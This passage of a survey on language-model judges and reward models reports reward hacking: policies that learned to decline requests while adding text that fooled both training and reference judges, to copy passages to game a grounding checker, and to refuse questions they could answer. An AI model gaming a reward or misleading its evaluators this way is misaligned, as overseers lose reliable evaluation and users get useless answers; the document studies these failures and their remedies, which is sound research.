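| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

The advantage of shared criteria over new ones grows from 0.3 to 1.5 points as the number of answers rises, which fits the explanation. The three benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty, so the number of answers may not be the only cause.

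Hu and colleagues then trained CE-RM-4B, a judge with 4 billion parameters. It first imitated about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max, then trained with GRPO on 5,700 preference pairs. For each question, it wrote four lists of criteria and used every list to score the preferred answer twice and the rejected answer twice. The reward for a list is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer scored higher:

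$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(s_j^{\text{preferred}} > s_k^{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where n is the number of times the judge scored each answer. If the preferred answer gets 8 and 6 and the rejected answer gets 7 and 5, the preferred one wins three of the four comparisons, and the criteria earn 0.75. Each evaluation also earns its own reward. The score of 8 beats both of the rejected answer's scores and earns 1, while the score of 6 beats only one and earns 0.5. This gives the judge a graded signal from data that record only which answer people or models preferred.

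Training made the scores much more stable. When the researchers generated four lists of criteria for the same question, the variance of an answer's scores averaged 1.42 for the original model and 0.44 for CE-RM-4B.

They then used several judges to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO on prompts from Tulu 3, an open collection of training data. The results below, again scored by language models, are for groups of eight answers.

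| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy before training) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1, 32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Similar judge without shared criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

CE-RM-4B produced the best policy on all three tests, and its lead exceeded the margins of error on the second version's two categories. The judge without shared criteria had similar training data and a similar number of rollouts, so the comparison is good evidence that a consistent standard helps. Smaller groups of four answers gave nearly the same results (78.3, 17.6 and 48.0) when the judge scored each answer four times and averaged the scores.

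The experiment doesn't test the other suggested cause, because none of the judges that trained these policies compared answers in pairs. In RLLM's chat experiments, an untrained model's pairwise comparisons produced a better policy than its pointwise scores, which is some evidence against that cause. Pairwise judging takes a lot of compute, but that wouldn't make its rewards worse.

The large gain on creative writing also warrants some caution. The policy's win rate more than tripled, from 14.4 to 49.1, while Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, scored 24.7. Because another language model gave the scores, it is hard to tell whether the policy became a much better writer or learned a style that language models favour.

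### Human votes and benchmark scores

The best evidence from human votes is older and involves scalar reward models. In a 2024 experiment by Frick and colleagues, nine reward models each picked from 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and copies of a Llama model were trained on those picks with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* lists detailed results.

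In the table, accuracy is how often the reward model predicted the human vote on hard prompts. Chatbot ranking measures how well its average scores rank 20 existing chatbots in the order people would, with 100 as a perfect match. The last column gives the trained copy's rating, based on the votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Chatbot ranking | Rating of trained copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-70B | 66.6 | 93.2 | 1216 |
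| Athene-8B | 64.6 | 90.5 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 76.1 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 69.0 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 89.2 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4 | 88.1 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6 | 95.5 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 76.4 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3 | 86.0 | 1172 |

The original Llama model was rated 1178. The copy trained with Athene-70B was rated 38 points higher, which means users would prefer it to the original about 55% of the time, so even the best reward model made a fairly small difference.

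Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 chatbots almost perfectly but was the least accurate of the nine models on individual pairs, and the copy trained on its choices was no better than the original. Averaging over many answers can put chatbots in the right order even if many of the individual choices are wrong, but DPO trains on those individual choices, so the copy inherits the errors. Across the nine models, accuracy in ranking chatbots had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained copies.

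Larger reward models did not reliably produce higher-rated copies either. The copy trained with InternLM2-7B was rated 31 points above the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version, a difference well outside the margin of error, and the largest reward model produced the lowest-rated copy.

Accuracy on human votes did better, with a correlation of up to 0.80, but that figure comes from only nine models. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.96. The figure is also the highest of several obtained by combining the prompt categories in different ways.

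Athene-8B's results also show how much a reward model's effect depends on the task. The copy trained with it came second in the 2024 votes. In RLLM, training with it lowered the policy's mathematics average from 35.2 to 29.8. The two experiments differ in subject, training method and policy, and a single benchmark score can't reflect all of these differences.

Hu and colleagues write that RewardBench 2, from 2025, correlates more strongly with the results of policy training than the original RewardBench did. But Aggarwal and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2, the best publicly available model on RewardBench 2, improved their policy's average mathematics score by only 0.8 points. They add that the benchmark's creators found that a top score doesn't guarantee a good policy.

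Both accounts can be true, because a correlation across many reward models allows for exceptions. Skywork-Reward-V2 also did well on AlpacaEval, where the policy trained with it scored within a point of the best. A general benchmark may therefore be a reasonable guide for general chat but a poor one for competition mathematics.

A judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers is probably a more useful measure than its accuracy on any fixed benchmark, since RLLM's judges got better at judging other models' answers without improving the policy. But it doesn't measure how well a judge separates good answers from slightly better ones, which may have mattered more than accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ratings.

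### A shopping agent on Taobao

Sun, Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba's shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall trained a judge for an agent that helps people find products. Their paper, *E-GenRM* (2026), reports a test with real users.

Their labels come from what shoppers did. The researchers collected more than 120 types of behaviour over a month and grouped them into shopping tasks that end in a purchase, with an average of 162 events each. A language model rewrote these events as conversations. If a shopper compared three products, for example, the conversation contains a request to explain their differences. The preferred response fits what the shopper did next, and the other is a copy of it with one deliberate fault, such as a false product detail. At the final step, the judge chooses between the product the shopper bought and a similar one they had considered. Annotators approved 94.2%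 of a sample of 500 examples.

The judge writes a weighted list of criteria and scores both responses on each one. After supervised training, it learned through GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + \lambda R_{\text{crit}}$$

where R_out rewards the correct choice, R_crit is the average share of the judge's assessments that the available evidence supports, and λ sets the weight of the second term. For each criterion, a checker gives the assessment of each response 1 if the evidence supports it, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge's comments on price are fully supported for both products, while its comments on material are partly supported for one and unsupported for the other. The two criteria earn 1 and 0.25, so R_crit is 0.625.

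The judge earns this bonus even when it chooses the wrong product, unlike the critique bonus that worked best for Wang, Wang and colleagues. But their bonus measured how similar the critique was to human reasons, whereas this one is based on a check of the facts.

The final 27-billion-parameter judge chose correctly in 87.4% of cases on the researchers' own benchmark, 7.0 points ahead of the next best model. Sun and colleagues then used it to train a shopping agent and ran a 14-day randomised comparison on Taobao. The share of conversations that gave effective shopping help rose by 1.39 percentage points, and user satisfaction rose by 2.33.

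These figures reflect what people want more closely than a GPT model's win rate does, but how to interpret them depends on the control group, which the paper's abstract doesn't identify. If the control was the agent before this round of training, the gain includes everything the extra training taught it, and a simpler reward might have produced the same gain. If the control was an agent trained in the same way with an untrained judge or a scalar reward model, the gain would be direct evidence that a better judge leads to more satisfied users.

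## How the trained model exploits the judge

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce answers that the judge scores highly. Early in training these are mostly better answers, because the judge's verdicts are usually right. Later, the policy may find answers that the judge overrates. If those earn the highest rewards, training favours them over good answers, and the reward keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving what the developer wanted the reward to measure.

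This can happen even with a judge that is almost always right. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of answer. At the start, 89.99% are ordinary answers that deserve 5 out of 10, 10% are good answers that deserve 7, and 0.01% are misleading answers that deserve 1. The judge scores the first two kinds correctly but gives misleading answers a 9. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model leads to these shares:

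$$p_t(k) = \frac{p_0(k)\, e^{t s_k}}{\sum_j p_0(j)\, e^{t s_j}}$$

Here p_0(k) is the starting share of answers of kind k, s_k is the judge's score for them, and t is one divided by the penalty weight. A larger t means stronger optimisation.

| Strength t | Misleading answers | Judge's average score | True average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
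| 2 | 4% | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 28% | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 75% | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 96% | 8.9 | 1.3 |

The judge is wrong about one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers. A benchmark built from those answers would give it an almost perfect score and would probably miss the error that later dominates training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern using a strong reward model in place of human judges. The strong model labelled the training data for other reward models and scored the policies trained against them. As Liu and colleagues summarise the results, the policies' rewards from those other models kept rising while the strong model's scores began to fall, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not measurably improve the strong model's scores.

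Some errors in a judge's scores do no harm. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high produces the same updates as a perfect judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested seven flawed rewards on the task of explaining why an access-control rule allowed or blocked an action, where a program can compute the true reward. Flaws that preserved the ranking of answers were harmless, and these included using a language model as the judge. The result covers one task and policies with 4 billion parameters. The judge in the example above does not preserve the ranking, since it ranks the worst answers first.

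### Judges that give only a score

Liu and colleagues used Gao's design to study judges, with gpt-oss-120b in place of people. They trained two kinds of Qwen3 judge on gpt-oss-120b's scores for about 164,000 examples. One kind, with 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, learned to write only a score. The other kind, with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters, also learned to reason, through distillation from gpt-oss-120b followed by GRPO.

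The judges then provided the rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At several points in training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

When judges wrote only a score, most policies eventually earned a 9, the highest possible reward, from the judge that trained them. gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies rose at first and then fell, and by the end every policy showed severe reward hacking. Larger judges generally led to a higher peak and a later fall, but none prevented the fall.

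A larger judge could therefore still be worth using if the developer stopped training at the peak. But the training judge's scores keep rising after the peak, so the developer needs scores from another source to find it.

### A policy that misled both judges

The policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to avoid the problem. They also approached the highest possible reward, but this time gpt-oss-120b's scores rose along with the training judge's. The rise was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

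Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy declined the user's request and added text that led the judge to treat declining as correct. Both judges gave high scores to these answers, which were useless to the user.

The sudden rise in scores may have begun when the policy found this strategy. If a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a certain kind of answer, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight answers contains one. But when one does appear and gets the highest reward in its group, the update makes that kind of answer more likely in later groups.

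The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training and was the judge for the second version of Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates on that benchmark, adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers. It includes a second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 8B policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
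| Llama 8B policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 came within three points of o3 on creative writing, and the pairwise policy nearly matched o3 on hard prompts too. Nemotron, a Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters, scored far lower on both. Without the adjustment for style, the pairwise policy won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. Liu and colleagues report that it also got its scores by misleading the judge.

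The two Qwen policies didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. The published examples come from Llama policies, so it is less clear how the Qwen policies got high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

### Why the reference score is not evidence of quality

This experiment defines gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as correct, which makes it cheap to compare many training judges. The method works as long as gpt-oss-120b's scores track the quality of the answers. Once a policy learns to produce answers that gpt-oss-120b overrates, a high score no longer distinguishes a good answer from a misleading one, and the training judge and gpt-oss-120b agree on the wrong verdict.

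The smaller judge also learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so it probably learned some of the same weaknesses. The policy could therefore learn to exploit gpt-oss-120b by training against the smaller judge, even though it never trained directly on gpt-oss-120b's scores. The result with GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judge, shows that the weakness isn't limited to those two models. But OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the result is weaker evidence about judges from other developers.

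Some of the slow improvement before step 700 may have been real, but the study can't show how much because it has no human ratings of the policies at any stage. The 89.6% score on creative writing therefore measures how GPT-4.1 judges these answers. The only evidence of what the answers are like is the researchers' own reading of them.

### What changed the outcome

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what caused the difference. They measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b as before, on a fixed set of answers.

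| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium effort |
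| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Higher, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement score was a poor guide to the outcome of training with it. Three of the judges scored about 86, but one led to ordinary reward hacking, one to a partial improvement and one to very high reference scores. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and it led to ordinary reward hacking.

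At 4 billion parameters, training the judge with GRPO alone, without distillation, lowered agreement only from 85.9 to 85.1, but the resulting policies did well only with the judge that had trained them. In the rubric experiment, gpt-oss-120b wrote criteria for each prompt, and the judge received them both during its own training and when it rewarded the policy. The criteria raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. The trained judge's agreement rose much less, and the policies trained with it still exploited it.

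Three further comparisons concern the judge's size, training and format:

- A distilled reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters led to a higher peak and less severe hacking than a score-only judge of the same size, but its policies still got worse as training continued.
- An untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning judge soon gave its policies higher rewards, while gpt-oss-120b's scores improved only slightly.
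- Pairwise judging didn't prevent hacking. The trained score-only type of judge picked gpt-oss-120b's preferred answer in 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge in 94.8%, and their policies diverged as they had with pointwise judges.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reasoning of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and suggest that feedback on the reasoning process may be critical. A less encouraging explanation could also fit the results. A judge trained only on scores develops its own way of reaching them, so its mistakes differ from gpt-oss-120b's. When the policy exploits those mistakes, gpt-oss-120b gives it low scores, which reveals the hacking. A distilled judge makes mistakes more like gpt-oss-120b's, so a policy that exploits them also scores well with gpt-oss-120b, and the evaluation misses the hacking. If so, the table mostly shows which judges share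 gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses.

Reasoning may still make a judge harder to exploit. Policies took longer to reach high rewards with the medium-effort judge than with the low-effort one, and longer with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge than with its counterpart that wrote only a score. Human ratings of policies trained with both kinds of judge would show whether that resistance also leads to better answers.

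The researchers also tried GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which measures drift by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They tested four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the Llama policy and the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge, and all four led to similar reward hacking. The calculation at the start of this section suggests why. The penalty sets t, which determines how far training goes, but it doesn't change which answers the judge ranks first. Quality in that example peaks at about 6.5 even at the best possible t, and a developer who sees only the judge's scores can't tell which t is best.

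### Copied sentences

Policies can also exploit much narrower rewards. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved passages, as a search assistant does. A checker with 7 billion parameters, which is not a reasoning judge trained with reinforcement learning, estimates whether the passages support each sentence of an answer. The reward is the share of sentences that the checker classifies as supported.

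A sentence copied from the passages almost always passes. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a the same share for sentences the model wrote itself, the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In an existing set of answers, human annotators found that 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. At those rates, a model that raises its share of copied sentences from 30% to 80% increases its reward from 0.91 to 0.96, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

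The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. The last column shows how often the answers contain the expected facts.

| Training | Reward | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) | Expected facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
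| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum by teaching the model to copy short passages. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty for copying prevented it but led the model to decline almost two thirds of the questions. Refusing still earned a high reward because an answer that makes no claims contains nothing for the checker to mark as unsupported.

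### A change of language

A model's behaviour can also drift when the reward leaves something out. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe Evon v3.3, a model with about 32 billion parameters for English and eight Indian languages. They trained it with reinforcement learning on four kinds of task with rule-checked rewards. It improved at mathematics, science and instruction following, but on tests where it had to extract an answer from a text in an Indian language, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

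No judge was involved in this drift. The rules never required an answer in the user's language, so changing to English cost the model nothing. When it did answer in the right script, its accuracy was about twice as high as before, which suggests that it could still read the texts. (Those cases are a selected minority, so the comparison is weak evidence.)

Adding a reward for the right language restored the habit in an experimental version. Compared with the original model, this version gained 14.6 points on tests in Indian languages and lost 5.4 in English. The released version gained 5.2 points in Indian languages and lost 1.7 in English.

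In a separate, unreleased experiment, Raj and colleagues trained a policy against a generative judge that beat a 235-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench. The training still weakened some of the policy's other abilities. The researchers then used distillation to restore 81% of the lost abilities while keeping most of the gains from the judge.

### Errors about one answer and errors about a category

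A judge can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs. Two policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges were prompted models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning to judge.

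A judge has to reject many answers to teach a policy to admit uncertainty. In the strictest setting, the researchers raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected the answer because its threshold was above 98%.

The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. At that rate, answering such a question earns an average reward of about 0.08, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". On new questions after training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

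Changing only the twelve verdicts by hand produced the effect. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused to name 5% of those capitals when all twelve verdicts were "correct" and 90% when all were "wrong". Overall accuracy and refusal rate would not have revealed the loss, because policies trained with random rejections at the same rate withheld about as many known answers in total, but spread across all subjects.

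Errors about single answers carried over much less. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Correct verdicts hardly carried over either, and a grader's knowledge corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar result for a very small model that learned single-digit multiplication. At a fixed rate of wrongly accepted answers, training suppressed a wrong answer less when more of the 64 problems shared it, and not at all when every problem did. Errors that follow a pattern are therefore more dangerous than random ones, but overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

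### Repairing the reward

Pham and colleagues tried to remove the benefit of copying instead of penalising it. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives a sentence no credit if it is copied or says nothing beyond the question. If p is the checker's probability that the passages support any other sentence, its credit is

$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

so a sentence at 50% earns nothing, one at 75% earns 0.58 and one at 95% earns 0.93. ASC also gives each sentence its own advantage. In one example, an answer had a copied sentence, an empty one and a well-supported one that the model had written itself. GRPO gave all three +0.5. ASC gave the last one +1.0 and the others −1.0.

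In tests of four models on five sets of questions, ASC lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by a median of 46%, according to checkers not used in training. Its average faithfulness reward was 90.6, lower than the 92.7 for GRPO with a KL penalty.

Human annotators found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after ASC training, compared with 33.2% before. In blind comparisons of 75 pairs of answers, they preferred the ASC model's answer in 22 and the original model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. That difference could be due to chance. They also preferred ASC to GRPO with a KL penalty, by 28 to 14, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference.

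ASC works because the researchers had already identified copying and empty sentences as the problem. Its copy test checks for matching strings, so a close paraphrase counts as original. The judge preferred a refusal when the passages couldn't answer a question, but ASC made models less likely to refuse.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) proposes a different fix for a medical agent that chooses which documents to retrieve. The agent is rewarded for accuracy only if its answer also passes a test of faithfulness to the evidence. This stops the agent from trading accuracy for faithfulness or vice versa, but it relies on the faithfulness test, and Pham and colleagues' results show that a policy can easily pass such a test by copying.

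Another option is a task that needs no judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that judges became less reliable as documents got longer. It describes tasks built from structured data, with rule-based rewards and answers that a database query can check. Yue and Vance had the policy produce its own answer key. Before training, it answered each question 32 times, and an answer that appeared at least 20 times was treated as correct. On average, training with this key came within 0.2 points of training with real answers, and the two policies refused to answer only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states that they had known. This method suits short factual answers, which can match exactly, but not essays or advice.

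### Rubrics, juries and warnings in the prompt

Combining several verdicts helps only if their errors differ. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the reasoning for rubrics. If the judge's error on each of M equally weighted criteria has variance τ² and the errors are independent, the total reward has an error variance of τ²/M. Ten criteria cut it by 90%. But if the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of c, the variance is

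$$\tau^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right)$$

If the errors on different criteria have a correlation of c = 0.5, averaging over ten criteria cuts the error variance by only 45%. Bhattarai and colleagues note that systematic errors don't average out at all. An answer that misleads the judge on every criterion gets a high total however long the rubric is, which may be why rubrics didn't protect Liu and colleagues' judge.

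Yue and Vance found the same limit when they combined judges. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states. It removed 85% and 95% of the category.

Warning the judge didn't work either. Liu and colleagues had seen misleading answers in early trials, so their prompts already told the judge to give such answers very low scores. After finding the new strategy, they rewrote the prompt several times to target it, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

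### Updating the judge

Liu and colleagues suggest changing judges during training, through new prompts, new rubrics or training on misleading answers, but they don't test this. The updates that helped *DeepSeekMath* relied on checkable final answers, which open-ended tasks lack.

Retraining the judge can correct its own mistakes but not those in the source of its new labels. In the score-only experiments, gpt-oss-120b gave the exploiting policies low scores, so retraining the judge on gpt-oss-120b's labels for their latest answers could have corrected the error. In the reasoning experiments, gpt-oss-120b gave the misleading answers high scores, so retraining on its labels would teach the judge to approve those answers with more confidence.

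### Held-out judges and human audits

A held-out judge takes no part in training and only evaluates the result. Such judges revealed the problem in Pham and colleagues' experiments. All the policies trained with standard rewards or penalties earned higher rewards than the original model, but two language models that compared whole answers preferred none of them to the original. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 still rated the misleading policy near the top, even though it was a different model from the reference judge and used different prompts and a different format. A held-out judge can therefore reveal a problem, but its approval is weak evidence that there isn't one.

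Reading a small sample of answers was enough to expose the Llama policy. If a share f of a policy's outputs has some fault, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A random sample of 100 outputs has a 99.4% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of answers, and a 63% chance if the fault affects 1%. The reader also has to recognise the fault. Someone reading a random sample would probably miss the refusals in Yue and Vance's experiments, because only about 2% of the training questions were about former states and a single "I don't know" looks reasonable.

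Yue and Vance therefore recommend an audit before training. The developer collects answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, or answers known to be correct, and counts how many the judge rejects in each category. If the judge rejects most of the answers in a category, the policy is likely to stop answering questions in that category. The developer should also count refusals by category after training.

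These audits need a reliable record of which answers are correct. Yue and Vance used Claude Sonnet 5.5 with reference answers to label them, then had three crowd workers check each of 200 items. The workers reached a clear decision on 189 and agreed with Claude's label on 93% of those. For answers that a trained policy had withheld and Claude had marked correct, they agreed in 85% of cases, so a few of the answers counted as losses may have been wrong and rightly withheld.

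## How closely verdicts match human choices

Most of the judges in earlier sections learned from answer keys, synthetic pairs or a stronger model's verdicts, but for open-ended tasks developers want judges that predict what people would choose. How well a judge seems to do this depends partly on the measure, since even a useless judge can score high on some measures.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. If one verdict is much more common than the other, two raters will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

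$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters gave each verdict as often as they do now, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level.

Suppose a person and a judge each mark 100 answers as pass or fail, and each passes 90. They both pass 83 answers, both fail 3, and disagree on 14, so raw agreement is 86%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22. The judge failed only three of the ten answers that the person failed. A judge that passed all 100 answers would have a higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of zero.

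*ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction following in long conversations, compares the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Each pair of judges agreed on 92.7–94.5% of items. But each judge passes about 90% of items, so two judges would agree on about 85% by chance. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.53 to 0.64.

When a benchmark shows pairs of answers in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 66% gives a kappa of 0.32. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap between the two to one very common category. But 80% agreement on two equally common categories would give almost the same kappa, 0.60, so a very common category isn't needed to explain the gap.

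Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to several raters, missing ratings and ordered scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, alpha can count ratings of 6 and 7 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 2 and 9.

Rank correlation compares how two raters order whole models by average score. It is usually much higher than agreement on single answers, because individual errors partly cancel in an average. The judges in *ComplexIF* ranked 14 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On PPE's hard prompts, Frick and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched only 67.7% of human votes, but its ranking of 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. Rank correlation matters when choosing between finished chatbots, but agreement on individual votes is what matters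 for training a policy.

### How often people agree with each other

People disagree about which answer is better, which limits how well any judge can predict one person's choice. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 80% of people prefer the same one. A judge that always picks that answer matches a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen people agree less often, in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. So a judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other isn't necessarily better than a careful person, because it may just be good at predicting the majority.

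More generally, if two people agree on a share h of pairs, the best possible accuracy against single human labels lies in the range

$$h \;\le\; a_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2h - 1}}{2}$$

The lower limit applies when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The upper limit applies when the split is the same on every pair, as in the example.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite agreement of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, so the best possible judge would match the human choice between 63% and 75% of the time. For SEAHORSE, a set of human ratings of summaries, Gehrmann gives 73% agreement between raters, so a judge could match a human rating at most 84% of the time.

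Experts don't always agree more. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts who compared the same research ideas agreed on overall quality in 56.8% of cases. (The paper also reports an alpha of about 0.60, which is too high for that raw agreement unless it counts a tie as only partly different from a win.)

How much people agree depends on what they are asked about an answer, so no single human ceiling applies to every question. MultiPref contains repeated human votes on pairs of chat answers. Wang and colleagues found that in 45.6% of its pairs, some annotators preferred one answer overall and some the other. For harmlessness, however, annotators agreed completely on 87% of the MultiPref examples. In HelpSteer2, 43.5% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

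Comparisons with a human majority need extra care. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that judges agreed with the majority more than pairs of annotators agreed with each other, but adds that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote removes some individual noise. In the 80% example, an ordinary person would match the majority of five others about 77% of the time, compared with 68% for one other person. A judge that scores 77% against the majority is therefore only doing as well as one more annotator.

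### J1 on answer keys and on human votes

The two halves of PPE, answer checks and human votes, can show whether a judge improved at both. Whitehouse and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Answer checks | Human votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, untrained | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| J1 8B | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 71.1 | 66.1 |
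| EvalPlanner 70B | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| J1 70B | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 71.3 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek scalar reward model, 27B | 66.7 | 68.3 |

At 70 billion parameters, J1's training added 7.2 points on answer checks and 0.4 on human votes. The true gain on human votes could easily be zero, since the standard error of a single score on 10,200 pairs is about 0.5. Voting over 32 runs raised the score on human votes only to 67.0, and DeepSeek's scalar model scored higher with less than half as many parameters.

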